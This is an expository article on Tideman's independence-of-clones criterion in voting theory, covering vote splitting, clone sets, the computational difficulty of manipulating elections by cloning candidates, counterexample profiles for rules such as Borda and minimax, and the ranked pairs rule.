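# Independence of clones and manipulation by candidate cloning

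## Vote splitting, clones and Tideman's criterion

A voting rule is independent of clones if, roughly, a group of near-identical candidates does equally well whether one of them runs or ten do. Most familiar rules lack this property, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman (1987) introduced in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*. In *Cloning in Elections*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) study how a campaign manager could exploit its absence by cloning candidates. They examine who can win this way and how hard it is to find the right cloning.

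Tideman's first example is his own election as class treasurer at the age of 12. He was running against Michelle and, after a quick calculation, nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. The two friends received 23 of the 36 votes between them but lost because of vote splitting. Each voter could name only one person, so anyone who liked both had to choose.

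Political parties are one remedy for vote splitting, since a party that nominates a single candidate keeps its supporters together. But as Tideman points out, the full electorate then never gets to choose among the similar candidates. If a voting rule prevented people from splitting a rival's vote by nominating a similar candidate, there would be one less reason to restrict voters' choice in this way.

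### Profiles, margins and voting rules

The school ballots recorded only first choices, so they cannot settle whom Charlotte's voters would have supported without her. To analyse the case, Tideman supposes fuller preferences. Each friend's voters rank the other friend second, and his own 13 voters also put Michelle second. A list of all the voters' rankings is a profile. Here is the profile of the school election, with the young Tideman as Nicolaus:

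| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Nicolaus | Michelle | Charlotte |
| 12 | Michelle | Charlotte | Nicolaus |
| 11 | Charlotte | Michelle | Nicolaus |

A profile determines the result of every head-to-head contest. Of the 36 voters, 23 prefer Michelle to Nicolaus and 13 prefer the reverse, so her majority margin over him is 23 − 13 = 10. Charlotte's margin over him is also 10, and Michelle's margin over Charlotte is 25 − 11 = 14. A candidate who beats every other candidate head to head is called a Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century theorist who argued that such a candidate ought to win. Michelle is the Condorcet winner here, but she lost. Many profiles have no Condorcet winner.

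A voting rule takes a profile and returns the winner, or co-winners in a tie. Eight rules recur in the work on cloning, and they treat the school profile as follows.

| Rule | How it picks the winner | Result on the school profile |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Nicolaus 13, Michelle 12, Charlotte 11 |
| Plurality with runoff | The two candidates with most first places meet head to head | Michelle beats Nicolaus 23 to 13 |
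| Veto | Fewest last places | Michelle 0, Charlotte 13, Nicolaus 23 |
| Borda | Most points, where each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate lower on the ballot | Michelle 48, Charlotte 34, Nicolaus 26 |
| k-approval | Most appearances in the voters' top k places | With k = 2: Michelle 36, Charlotte 23, Nicolaus 13 |
| Maximin, or minimax | Most votes in the candidate's own worst head-to-head contest | Michelle 23, Nicolaus 13, Charlotte 11 |
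| Copeland | Most head-to-head wins minus losses | Michelle 2, Charlotte 0, Nicolaus −2 |
| Alternative vote | The candidate with fewest first places drops out and those votes pass to the next choice, until someone has a majority | Charlotte drops out, then Michelle beats Nicolaus 23 to 13 |

The alternative vote, known in the US as instant runoff voting, is the single transferable vote for one seat. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, notes that Ireland, Australia and some US states use it or its multi-seat form in public elections. In the two rules that proceed by rounds, a tie in one round can affect who wins. The convention in this literature is to consider every way of breaking the tie and to count as a winner any candidate who wins under at least one of them.

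Definitions vary slightly between authors. Tideman scores minimax by a candidate's worst margin, while Elkind and colleagues count votes. If every voter submits a ranking without ties, the margin is twice the number of votes minus the number of voters, so both versions pick the same winner. Their Copeland scores also differ, because Tideman counts only wins, but the two versions can disagree only when a head-to-head contest is tied. The margins alone also determine the Borda winner. Michelle's margins add up to 10 + 14 = 24, Charlotte's to −4 and Nicolaus's to −20, which gives the same order as the points in the table.

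Seven of the eight rules elect Michelle. However, Charlotte's nomination is only one kind of manipulation by cloning, and some of those seven rules are vulnerable to another kind.

### Clone sets and the two conditions

A clone set is a group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, such that no voter ranks an outside candidate between two members. Where ballots allow ties, no voter may rank an outsider level with a member either. The size limits exclude trivial cases, because an outsider cannot split a single candidate and the full list has no outsiders. An election therefore needs at least three candidates to contain clones.

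Take three voters and four candidates, a, b, c and d, and ask whether a and b are clones.

| Voter | A profile that passes | A profile that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | d, b, a, c | b, d, a, c |
| 3 | c, a, b, d | c, a, b, d |

In the left-hand profile, a and b are next to each other on all three ballots, so they form a clone set. Voter 2 prefers b to a while the others prefer a to b, but clones can appear in any order as long as they stay together. The candidates a, b and c also form a clone set, because d always comes first or last, so one clone set can contain another.

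In the right-hand profile, voter 2 has moved d down one place, to between b and a. This swap destroys both clone sets and creates no new one. Clones always get the same vote totals against any outsider, because every voter who prefers one clone to the outsider also prefers the other. On the left, a and b each beat both c and d by two votes to one. On the right, b beats d by three votes to none, but a still beats d by only two to one.

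The condition is so fragile that real elections will rarely meet it exactly. Delemazure thinks perfect clones are unlikely in any large political election, because some of the many voters will have unconventional preferences. He still expects the property to give some indication of how a rule behaves when candidates are nearly clones, but whether it does is an empirical question.

A rule is independent of clones, on Tideman's definition, if two conditions hold whenever there are clones on the ballot:

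1. A member of the clone set wins if and only if some member of it wins after one of the clones leaves the ballot.
2. An outsider wins if and only if that outsider wins after one of the clones leaves the ballot.

Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, put this more formally. Write A for the list of candidates, V(A) for the set of winners, C for a clone set and x for any clone in C. Deleting x from every ballot, and leaving the rankings otherwise as they were, gives the winners V(A∖x). The conditions then read:

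- C contains a member of V(A) if and only if C∖x contains a member of V(A∖x).
- For every y outside C, y is in V(A) if and only if y is in V(A∖x).

Plurality violates both conditions on the school profile. Nicolaus, who is outside the clone set, wins when Michelle and Charlotte both run, but without Charlotte, Michelle beats him by 23 to 13. Whether a clone wins, and whether Nicolaus wins, therefore depends on how many of the clones run.

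If ties never occurred, the second condition would be enough, because it would imply the first. When a clone is the sole winner, no outsider wins, so by the second condition no outsider wins after a clone is removed, and the winner must again be a clone. The first condition does not imply the second, because removing a clone might shift victory from one outsider to another without any clone winning before or after. Both conditions are needed when ties are possible, since a clone can join or leave a tie at the top while an outsider stays in it throughout, which can violate the first condition without violating the second.

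Neither condition determines which clone should win. If Michelle and Charlotte are clones and Michelle is winning, a third friend's withdrawal could make Charlotte the winner without violating the criterion. A stricter property, composition consistency, also governs the choice within the clone set.

Others besides Tideman arrived at these ideas. He credits Chaudhuri and Roy, who defined a "party or ideological group" in a 1984 paper just as he defines clones. They also stated two "no gain no loss nonproliferation criteria" that correspond to his own pair, and mentioned some of the same results about particular rules without proving them. In 1986 T. M. Zavist, who later became Tideman's co-author, was working on approval voting, under which voters may support as many candidates as they like. Zavist's "adjacent candidates" are clones that come in pairs, and his "adjacency preservation" is independence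 of such pairs.

### When clones help

The treasurer's trick hurt a candidate by adding a clone of that candidate. Under the Borda rule, the incentive is instead to clone the candidate one supports. Tideman observes that a candidate gains on the others if the ballot also contains someone whom every voter ranks immediately below that candidate.

In the class election, Nicolaus loses a straight race to Michelle by 13 votes to 23, under Borda as under plurality. Suppose the class had used Borda, he had nominated his own best friend instead of hers, and every voter had ranked the friend just below him. Thirteen voters would then rank the candidates Nicolaus, friend, Michelle, and 23 would rank them Michelle, Nicolaus, friend. Nicolaus would win with 13 × 2 + 23 × 1 = 49 points to Michelle's 23 × 2 = 46. He gains an extra point from all 36 voters, who all rank the friend below him, whereas Michelle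 gains one only from the 23 who already preferred her. The same nomination would win for him under veto, because no voter would then rank him last.

In an example from Elkind and colleagues, an electronics website asks customers to vote for their two favourite cameras (2-approval) from a list with one model of each brand. Of the customers, 60% prefer Sony to Nikon to Kodak, and the other 40% prefer Kodak to Nikon to Sony. Nikon is in everyone's top two and wins with 100%, against 60% for Sony and 40% for Kodak. If Sony enters a second, similar model, the customers who prefer Sony would probably vote for both Sonys, leaving Nikon with only the 40% who prefer Kodak. Each Sony model would then have 60%, and a Sony camera would win.

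This result is a problem even though 60% of the customers preferred Sony all along. The customers' opinions of the brands are the same in both contests, and the winner changed because one company offered more models. The advantage also doesn't last. With four Sony models and Sony customers who spread their votes evenly, each model would get only 30%, and Nikon and Kodak would tie for first place with 40% each. The first extra clone therefore helps Sony while the third hurts it, even though the voting rule and the customers' opinions stay the same. The majority has a clearer complaint about Nicolaus's Borda victory, since 23 of 36 voters put Michelle first and she loses the post because of the clone.

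### The case for the criterion

Zavist and Tideman use a spatial picture to explain why a good rule should ignore clones. Candidates occupy positions in a space of attributes, such as how far left or right they stand on taxes and how experienced they are, and voters have preferences over positions in that space. If every voter sees two candidates as standing at the same point, no third candidate can come between them on anyone's ballot. An election in this picture is essentially a choice among points, so one would not expect an attractive rule to choose a different point because more candidates stand at it.

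Suppose x and y are clones, every voter prefers x to y, and x deserves to win. Under independence of clones, if x drops out, y should win, even though every voter ranked y below x. The criterion treats the two clones as sharing one position in the voters' rankings, and y still holds that position after x leaves.

Their second argument concerns consistency across different lists of candidates. Ideally, a losing candidate's withdrawal would never change the winner, whether or not the loser was a clone. Majority cycles make this impossible for any rule that follows the majority in two-candidate races. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. If the rule elects a and b then withdraws, c beats a by two votes to one, so the rule must switch to c. If the rule elects b or c instead, the withdrawal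 of one of the losers likewise changes the winner.

Independence of clones is weaker than the ideal because it constrains the rule only when the candidate who withdraws is a clone. The three-voter cycle contains no clones, since each pair of candidates has the third between them on one of the ballots. Zavist and Tideman therefore present the criterion as a weakened form of consistency that some practical rules meet and others do not, which makes it useful for comparing them.

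The spatial argument has a gap, however. It infers adjacency from likeness, since candidates at the same point will never be separated on a ballot. The criterion uses only the ballots, so it has to infer likeness from adjacency. Zavist and Tideman concede that this inference is not strictly valid. A set of candidates might stay together merely because no voter happened to hold the preferences that would divide them. They claim only that unbroken adjacency is consistent with the candidates' being arbitrarily close to one another.

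This can easily go wrong, as it does in the camera contest even before Sony adds anything. Every customer ranks Nikon next to both Sony and Kodak, so Nikon forms one clone set with Sony and another with Kodak. Yet Sony and Kodak are at opposite ends of everyone's ballot, and nothing suggests that Nikon resembles either of them. Delemazure's analysis of standard profiles shows that the pattern is general. If all voters share one ranking, or if half of them hold a ranking and the other half its reverse, then any two neighbours in that ranking are perfect clones, however different they may be.

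Suppose a rule is independent of clones and follows the majority when only two candidates stand. In the original three-camera contest, Nikon and Kodak are accidental clones, so removing Nikon cannot affect whether Sony wins. Sony then beats Kodak by 60 to 40, so it must also win the full contest, and by the first condition neither Nikon nor Kodak may share the victory. The criterion thus rules out the compromise camera, which nobody ranked last, because of a similarity that may not exist. Sony is still a respectable winner, since it was the first choice of 60% and the Condorcet winner, but that defence rests on majority rule and not on the spatial picture.

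The gap matters less when voters' opinions vary. Zavist and Tideman note that if three candidates occupy three different points, then for any one of them, some possible preferences rank it between the other two. A more diverse electorate is more likely to include voters with such preferences, so a clone set that no voter splits is stronger evidence that its candidates are really similar. However, Delemazure expects perfect clones to be rarest in large, diverse electorates.

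### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

Elkind and colleagues stress that a manipulator needs to know exactly which candidates to clone and how many times, and that finding this out may take a great deal of computation. If each of ten candidates can run in one to five copies, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. With twenty candidates there are about 95 trillion.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists treat such algorithms as fast. Trying every combination takes more than polynomial time, so the question is whether another method can do it in polynomial time.

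For many problems, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm, although checking a proposed answer is quick. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku, which can be difficult to solve but takes seconds to check. Cloning problems are often similar, because anyone given the number of clones and the order in which each voter ranks them can check the result by counting the votes. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

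The P versus NP problem is the question of whether such an algorithm exists, and MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* still listed it as open in late November 2026. According to Basu and Sabin, most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. If they are right, a proof that some form of cloning is NP-hard means that there is no fast general method for finding the right clones.

The idea that computational difficulty might protect elections from manipulation goes back to *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989). The paper presents a voting rule under which the winner is easy to compute, but working out how to manipulate the result is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP), even for a voter who knows everyone else's preferences. It also found that many standard rules offer no such protection. Even where the protection exists,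 it is limited, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases that a general algorithm must handle, and a particular election may be far easier. With three candidates and one to five copies of each, a manipulator has only 125 combinations of clone numbers to check.

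## Testing a voting rule for independence of clones

To test a rule, one looks for a profile in which deleting a clone changes the result in a way that Tideman's two conditions forbid. One such profile is enough to show that the rule fails. If none turns up, the next step is to prove that none exists, because there are infinitely many possible profiles and no search can check them all.

A test only needs to delete one clone at a time. Deleting a clone from a set of three or more leaves the others as clones, so a rule that passes whenever one clone is deleted also passes when several are deleted in turn. The test still has to cover clone sets of every size, because some rules pass with two clones and fail with three.

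Delemazure and Peters (2024), in *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences*, use linear programming to search for counterexamples to independence of clones under rules that eliminate candidates round by round according to points. They fix one elimination order for the election with the clone and another for the election without it, and treat the share of voters who hold each possible ranking as an unknown. Each elimination then becomes a linear inequality, and a solver either finds shares that produce both orders or shows that none do.

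### A profile that six rules fail

Tideman found a profile of 48 voters and five candidates that defeats a remarkable number of rules.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 9 | v, w, x, y, z |
| 8 | w, v, x, z, y |
| 15 | x, z, y, w, v |
| 16 | y, z, v, w, x |

Every voter ranks v next to w and y next to z, so there are two clone sets. The next table gives each candidate's majority margin over the candidate at the head of the column. Ordering the candidates by row total gives the Borda ranking.

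| | v | w | x | y | z | Total | Total without w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 2 | 18 | −14 | −14 | −8 | −10 |
| w | −2 | 0 | 18 | −14 | −14 | −12 | |
| x | −18 | −18 | 0 | 16 | 16 | −4 | 14 |
| y | 14 | 14 | −16 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| z | 14 | 14 | −16 | −2 | 0 | 10 | −4 |

Borda elects y, with a total of 14. Deleting w removes one row and one column and leaves every other margin unchanged. Candidate y then loses the 14 points it earned by beating w, and x regains the 18 points it lost to w. The totals become 14 for x and 0 for y, so x wins.

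Neither x nor y is a clone of w. The first condition holds because neither v nor w wins before or after the deletion, but the second fails because the deletion changes which non-clone wins. Candidates x and y each have the same result against v as against w, and Borda counts that result twice. This helps y, who beats both clones, and hurts x, who loses to both.

Deleting w from the same profile also tests the other rules from the opening section:

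| Rule | Winner with w | Winner without w |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | y | v |
| Plurality with runoff | x | y |
| Veto | w | y |
| Borda | y | x |
| 2-approval | z | x |
| Copeland | y | x and y tie |
| Minimax | v and w tie | v |
| Alternative vote | y | y |

Six of the eight rules fail. Minimax passes, because the conditions allow a clone to drop out of a tie when it leaves the ballot. The alternative vote also passes, since it elects y both times. Deleting v, y or z instead reveals no violation by either rule, but this is evidence from only one profile, and minimax does fail on others.

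### Why minimax fails with three clones

Tideman's counterexample for minimax has 27 voters.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | w, x, y, z |
| 5 | x, y, w, z |
| 4 | y, w, x, z |
| 5 | z, w, x, y |
| 4 | z, x, y, w |
| 3 | z, y, w, x |

Candidate z comes first or last on every ballot, so w, x and y are clones. The margins are:

| | w | x | y | z | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 9 | −5 | 3 | −5 |
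| x | −9 | 0 | 13 | 3 | −9 |
| y | 5 | −13 | 0 | 3 | −13 |
| z | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

Minimax elects z, who loses to every other candidate, but by only 3 votes each time. Each clone loses to another clone by more, since w beats x by 9, x beats y by 13 and y beats w by 5. Deleting w breaks this cycle, and x then wins by beating both y and z. Deleting x or y instead would also elect one of the remaining clones, so z wins only when all three clones run.

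Under minimax, two clones can't both be hurt by running against each other. They have the same margins against every outsider, so an outsider's worst result is the same whether one or both of them stand. The only new contest is between the clones. At least one of them wins or ties it, and that clone does as well as it would have done alone. With three clones, each can lose badly to another, so all three can do worse than one would have done alone.

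A search limited to pairs of clones would miss this failure. In the 27-voter profile, no two of w, x and y are clones by themselves, because each of the three appears between the other two on some ballot. Delemazure defines independence of clones for pairs only, and minimax satisfies that version.

A counterexample shows that a rule can fail, but not how often. Tideman thinks the failures of minimax are extremely improbable. In the cases he found, the clones form a cycle among themselves, and either that cycle is inside a larger one or the clones beat an outsider by less than the weakest margin in their own cycle. He suggests that the simplicity of minimax may justify accepting these rare failures for all but the most sophisticated electorates. He is more critical of plurality and Borda, under which clones matter in quite ordinary elections.

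### Proving that a rule passes

Single transferable vote for one seat, also called the alternative vote, is independent of clones. Tideman proves this by following the ballots through the count. Suppose several clones replace one candidate, a. Because the clones are next to one another on every ballot, the ballots that would have counted for a at any stage now count for one of the clones, and every other candidate has the same votes as before.

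If a clone drops out while at least one other clone remains, its ballots all pass to other clones, because no voter ranks an outsider between them. If an outsider drops out while at least two clones remain, it has no more votes than any single clone, and so no more than all the clones together. The same outsider would therefore have dropped out at this point if a had stood without clones. So the clones cannot change the order in which outsiders drop out. Once only one clone remains, it holds all the votes that a would have held, and the rest of the count is identical. This is true however many clones started, so deleting one makes no difference.

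In the 48-voter profile, for example, candidate z has no first places and drops out, followed by w with 8. Those 8 ballots pass to v, who now has 17 votes, the same total as if w had never stood. Then x drops out with 15 votes, and y beats v by 31 to 17.

The proof requires each outsider's votes to stay the same when a clone enters, and a seemingly fair change to the rule can break this condition. Delemazure and Peters consider ballots on which voters may rank candidates equal. One natural method divides a voter's single point equally among the candidates at the top of the ballot. A new clone at the top then reduces the share of any outsider tied with it. In their example, candidate a has 3 points and every other candidate has 4, so a drops out first, and two clones, c and c′, win. Without c′, a has 4.5 points and b has 4, so b drops out first and a wins. If each candidate at the top receives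 a full point instead, a method they call Approval-IRV, outsiders keep their scores and the proof holds.

The other rule that passes in Tideman's survey is GOCHA, which he named after Thomas Schwartz's "general optimal choice axiom". Its winners are now usually called the Schwartz set. A set of candidates is undominated if nobody outside it beats anybody inside it head to head. A candidate wins if they belong to an undominated set that contains no smaller undominated set. The rule ignores the size of the margins. Clones have the same results against every outsider, so if a chain of victories connects two outsiders through a deleted clone, it can run through a remaining clone instead. Deleting a clone therefore cannot change which outsiders win or whether any clone wins.

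In the 27-voter profile the Schwartz set is w, x and y, and without w it is x alone. The rule never elects z, so it avoids the mistake that minimax makes, but it does so by declaring a tie among everyone in the cycle. In the 48-voter profile all five candidates tie. Tideman wants a voting rule to be resolvable, which means that for each tied candidate, some extra ballot would make that candidate the sole winner. One extra ballot changes each margin by one vote, and the weakest margin in the cycle of w, x and y is 5, so one ballot can't break that tie. Tideman concludes that the Schwartz set is "only half a voting rule".

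Proofs of this kind can rest on unstated assumptions. In *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover*, Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021) used a computer-checkable language to write out the proof that a newer rule, Split Cycle, is independent of clones. It was the most involved proof in their project. The project as a whole showed that their initial definitions lacked some assumptions, such as that certain sets are not empty, but the results held once they added them.

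Even a correct proof of independence of clones covers only the entry and exit of clones. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) discusses a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which used the alternative vote. Of every 100 voters, 37 rank the Republican first, then the Democrat, then the Progressive; 29 rank them Democrat, Progressive, Republican; and 34 rank them Progressive, Democrat, Republican. The Democrat would beat either rival head to head but has the fewest first places and is eliminated, so the Progressive wins. Without the Republican, who is not a clone of either rival, the Democrat would have won by 66 to 34.

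The Democrat and the Progressive are clones of each other, and the Republican's entry changes which of them wins. This does not violate the criterion, because the Republican is not a clone of either. Independence of clones therefore does not protect against all spoilers.

### Tideman's verdicts on thirteen rules

Tideman compared 13 existing rules on four criteria: independence of clones, Condorcet consistency, resolvability and non-negative responsiveness. Condorcet consistency requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Non-negative responsiveness, now usually called monotonicity, requires that a winning candidate still win if a voter moves that candidate up the ballot and changes nothing else.

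| Rule | How it picks the winner | Independence of clones | Other criteria it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Fails: school election | Condorcet consistency |
| Approval voting | Most approvals; voters may approve any number of candidates | Fails: school election | Condorcet consistency |
| Alternative vote | Fewest first places drops out each round | Passes | Condorcet consistency, monotonicity |
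| Schwartz set | All members of the smallest undominated sets | Passes | Resolvability |
| Coombs | Most last places drops out each round | Fails: y wins, but without z, y drops out first | Condorcet consistency, monotonicity |
| Borda | Highest total of margins | Fails: y wins, but x does without w | Condorcet consistency |
| Black | The Condorcet winner, or the Borda winner if there is none | Fails: same as Borda | None |
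| Condorcet's own rule | Top of the ordering that agrees best with the margins overall | Fails: y wins, but v does without w and z | None |
| Copeland | Most head-to-head wins | Fails: y wins, but ties with x without w | Resolvability |
| Simplified Dodgson | Smallest total of losing margins | Fails: y wins, but v does without z | None |
| Nanson | Everyone with a below-average Borda score drops out each round | Fails: y wins, but x does without w | Monotonicity |
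| Minimax | Least bad worst margin | Fails: z wins, but x does without w | None |
| Young | Condorcet winner on the largest possible subset of the ballots | Fails: z wins, but x does without w | None |

The 27-voter profile shows the failures of minimax and Young's rule, and the 48-voter profile shows those of the rules listed from Coombs to Nanson. Tideman deleted two clones to test Condorcet's own rule, but deleting only w would have been enough, because x then wins. Young's rule, like minimax, can handle clones in pairs.

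No rule in the table meets all four criteria. Five fail only independence of clones, and the two that satisfy it fail another criterion that Tideman considered important. He designed the ranked pairs rule to fill this gap. Two later rules, Schulze's and Split Cycle, are also independent of clones, but Delemazure notes that most well-studied rules are not.

Approval ballots contain no rankings, so Tideman tests approval voting by supposing that voters have rankings in mind and that everyone in the school election approves only their first choice. The result is then the same as under plurality, so approval voting fails too. It passes only for what Tideman calls "perfect clones", candidates that no voter distinguishes between. A voter who approves one perfect clone can be expected to approve them all, so the number of clones does not affect whether one of them wins.

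If a tie is broken by drawing one of the tied candidates at random, even perfect clones could gain, because a group of clones would have more chances of being drawn. Tideman proposes drawing voters at random instead and using their approvals, one voter at a time, to narrow down the tied candidates. Only candidates whom no voter distinguishes would then enter a final draw.

One can also treat an approval ballot as a complete ranking with two levels. Delemazure and Peters define clones for such ballots by requiring each voter to rank any other candidate above all the clones, below all of them, or level with all of them. If a voter approves Michelle but not Charlotte, the two are not clones, because Nicolaus must be level with one and not the other. On this definition only perfect clones are clones, and approval voting passes. So the disagreement is about whether to count preferences that voters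 have but cannot express on the ballot.

### Deleting clones before the count

Officials could try to repair a rule that fails by looking for clones before counting, holding a contest among each set of clones and keeping only the winner. They could then apply any rule they liked to the remaining candidates. Tideman agrees that this could produce rules that are independent of clones, but he finds them unsatisfying because they lack "coherence".

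Tideman's objection to searching for clones first is geometric. If a rule treats all voters alike and depends only on proportions, one can picture each profile as a point whose coordinates are the shares of voters who hold each ranking. The rule divides this space into regions, one for each winner. A two-stage rule that first searches for clones uses one procedure at the points where clones exist and another at the points next to them. The regions therefore have ragged edges where the two procedures meet, and Tideman takes this as evidence that such a rule is not an appropriate way to assign winners.

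A variant of the school election illustrates the objection. Suppose 15 voters rank Nicolaus, Michelle, Charlotte; 11 rank Michelle, Charlotte, Nicolaus; and 10 rank Charlotte, Michelle, Nicolaus. The officials find that Michelle and Charlotte are clones. Michelle beats Charlotte by 26 to 10, so the officials remove Charlotte from the ballot, and Michelle then beats Nicolaus by 21 to 15. If one of Nicolaus's supporters instead ranks Michelle first, Nicolaus second and Charlotte third, Michelle and Charlotte are no longer clones, and all three stay on the ballot. Nicolaus then wins under plurality with 14 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 10, so Michelle loses the election because a voter moved her up to first place.

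Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, develop a general version of the repair that also handles clone sets inside other clone sets. It works on any rule that treats the candidates alike, and it preserves Condorcet consistency and fast computation. But it does not preserve monotonicity, or participation, the guarantee that a voter never does better by not voting. As in the school example, this is because a changed or added ballot can change which candidates are clones.

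Berker and colleagues respond with weaker versions of these properties, which apply only to changes that leave the clone sets intact, and prove that the repair preserves them. The weaker versions make sense if clone sets reflect candidates' lasting positions, so that no realistic change in the ballots would alter them. This is a strong assumption, because one unusual ballot can destroy a clone set. They see more use for the repair where copies are easy to make, as with web pages or AI outputs, than in political elections.

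### Results about whole families of rules

Testing rules one at a time doesn't show whether a similar, untested rule might pass. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2014) answer this question for scoring rules and runoff scoring rules in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*. A scoring rule awards points for each position on the ballot and elects the candidate with the most points. A runoff scoring rule eliminates the candidate with the fewest points, recounts, and repeats until one candidate is left. Single transferable vote is the runoff version of plurality, and Coombs is the runoff version of veto.

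Two ballots show why most of these rules fail. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates a, c, b, d and another ranks them b, d, a, c. Candidates c and d each have one second place and one last place, so they tie under any system of points. If a clone of a is added directly after a on both ballots, c drops to third on the first ballot, but d is still second on the second. Candidates c and d then no longer tie, unless second and third place carry the same number of points. Freeman and colleagues add further ballots that push these two candidates to the top or the bottom, so that breaking the tie changes who wins or who drops out.

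This argument rules out points for any place except first and last. Freeman and colleagues prove that, even with only those points, no ordinary scoring rule is independent of clones except the trivial one that always declares all candidates tied. Plurality, veto, Borda and k-approval therefore all fail.

Runoff scoring rules do better, and four types pass. One is single transferable vote. Another eliminates the candidate with the fewest last places, so being ranked last helps a candidate. The other two give points for both first and last place. Single transferable vote is the only one of the four that also satisfies weak unanimity, a mild requirement that if every voter submits the same ranking, the rule must be able to return that ranking.

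However, the condition in this theorem is stronger than Tideman's, which concerns only the winners. Freeman and colleagues treat a rule as producing a full ranking of the candidates, in reverse order of elimination. Adding clones must leave that whole ranking unchanged, ignoring every clone except the highest-placed. They did not know whether other runoff scoring rules might pass if only the winners mattered.

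Delemazure and Peters work only with winners, on ballots that allow equal rankings. They prove that with four or more candidates, Approval-IRV is the only rule of this kind that is independent of clones and respects cohesive majorities. Respecting cohesive majorities means that if more than half the voters rank the same candidate top, possibly tied with others, then at least one of those voters must also rank the winner top. Because the theorem relies on this second substantial condition, it does not show that independence of clones is enough to single out the rule.

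A theorem in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (Goto, August 2026) appears to contradict much of this. Goto shows that plurality, the standard example of a rule that fails independence of clones, is the only rule that satisfies a certain clone condition and three others. One of the three requires equal treatment of voters, and another requires equal treatment of candidates. The third, consistency, requires that if two separate groups of voters have overlapping sets of winners, the combined electorate elects exactly the candidates in the overlap.

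The conflict disappears once one looks at the clone condition, 1-Clone Invariance. It differs from Tideman's criterion in two ways:

- **The order of the clones.** In Goto's condition, every voter ranks the new candidate immediately below the original. Tideman lets voters rank clones in any order.
- **The permitted result.** Goto requires exactly the same set of winners as before, so the new candidate may not win or even share a tie. Tideman allows one clone to win in place of another.

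Plurality satisfies Goto's condition because a candidate whom everyone ranks below the original gets no first-place votes. If all 23 supporters of the two friends had ranked Michelle above Charlotte, Charlotte's nomination would not have taken any votes from Michelle. The vote split because 11 of the 23 preferred Charlotte, and Goto's condition excludes such profiles.

Neither Goto's condition nor Tideman's implies the other, since plurality satisfies only Goto's and the Schwartz set satisfies only Tideman's. To see why the Schwartz set fails Goto's, suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, and a clone of a is inserted just below a on each ballot. The clone loses to a but beats b, so it joins the cycle and ties for first place, which Goto's condition forbids. Single transferable vote satisfies both conditions, but Goto's theorem excludes it because it lacks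 consistency.

Goto also considers voters who disagree about the order of the clones. Among the voters who share any given ranking of the original candidates, a fixed fraction p are assumed to rank the original above its clone, and the rest rank it below. The weaker requirement here allows the clone to win as long as the winners among the original candidates stay the same. With four or more candidates and any p strictly between 0 and 1, only the trivial scoring rule meets this requirement.

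## Rules that pass, and how ties can undo them

Tideman was looking for a rule that met all four criteria in his survey: independence of clones, Condorcet consistency, monotonicity and resolvability.

Minimax came close, since it goes wrong only with three or more clones. In the 27-voter profile that defeats it, the mistaken winner is outside the Schwartz set. An obvious repair is therefore to apply minimax only to the members of that set. Tideman considered this and found another profile of 27 voters on which it fails:

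| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | v, w, x, y, z |
| 3 | z, y, v, w, x |
| 6 | y, z, w, x, v |
| 3 | w, x, v, z, y |
| 5 | z, x, v, w, y |
| 3 | y, x, v, w, z |

Here v, w and x are clones. Each of them beats y by 3 votes, y beats z by 5, and z beats each of them by 1. These cycles put all five candidates in the Schwartz set, so restricting minimax to that set changes nothing. Among the clones, w beats x by 11, v beats w by 9 and x beats v by 7, so every clone has a loss of at least 7. Minimax elects y, whose worst loss is 3. If v withdraws, w's only remaining loss is to z, by 1 vote, so removing one clone changes the winner from the outsider y to w.

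Tideman concluded from this failure that the size of the majorities among clones must not affect a rule's choice between a clone and an outsider.

### Ranked pairs

His own rule, ranked pairs, builds a ranking of all the candidates from their head-to-head results:

1. List the majorities in order, from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Go down the list. Keep each majority as a requirement that its winner finish above its loser, but skip it if it contradicts the majorities already kept.
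3. Stop when only one ranking meets all the requirements, and elect the candidate at the top.

On the profile above, the count runs as follows:

| Majority | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| w over x | 11 | Keep |
| v over w | 9 | Keep |
| x over v | 7 | Skip, because v is above w and w is above x |
| y over z | 5 | Keep |
| v, w and x over y | 3 each | Keep |
| z over v, w and x | 1 each | Skip, because all three are above y and y is above z |

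The final ranking is v, w, x, y, z, so v wins. Without v, the same steps give w, x, y, z, so w, another clone, wins, as the criterion allows. The large margins at the top of the list determine only how the clones rank against each other.

The rule also has the other three properties. Nobody beats a Condorcet winner, so no requirement can place anyone above that candidate. When a winner gains support, their victories move up the list and their defeats move down. If several candidates tie, adding a ballot that copies a final ranking with the desired candidate on top breaks the tie, because it strengthens every majority that agrees with the ranking and weakens every majority that doesn't.

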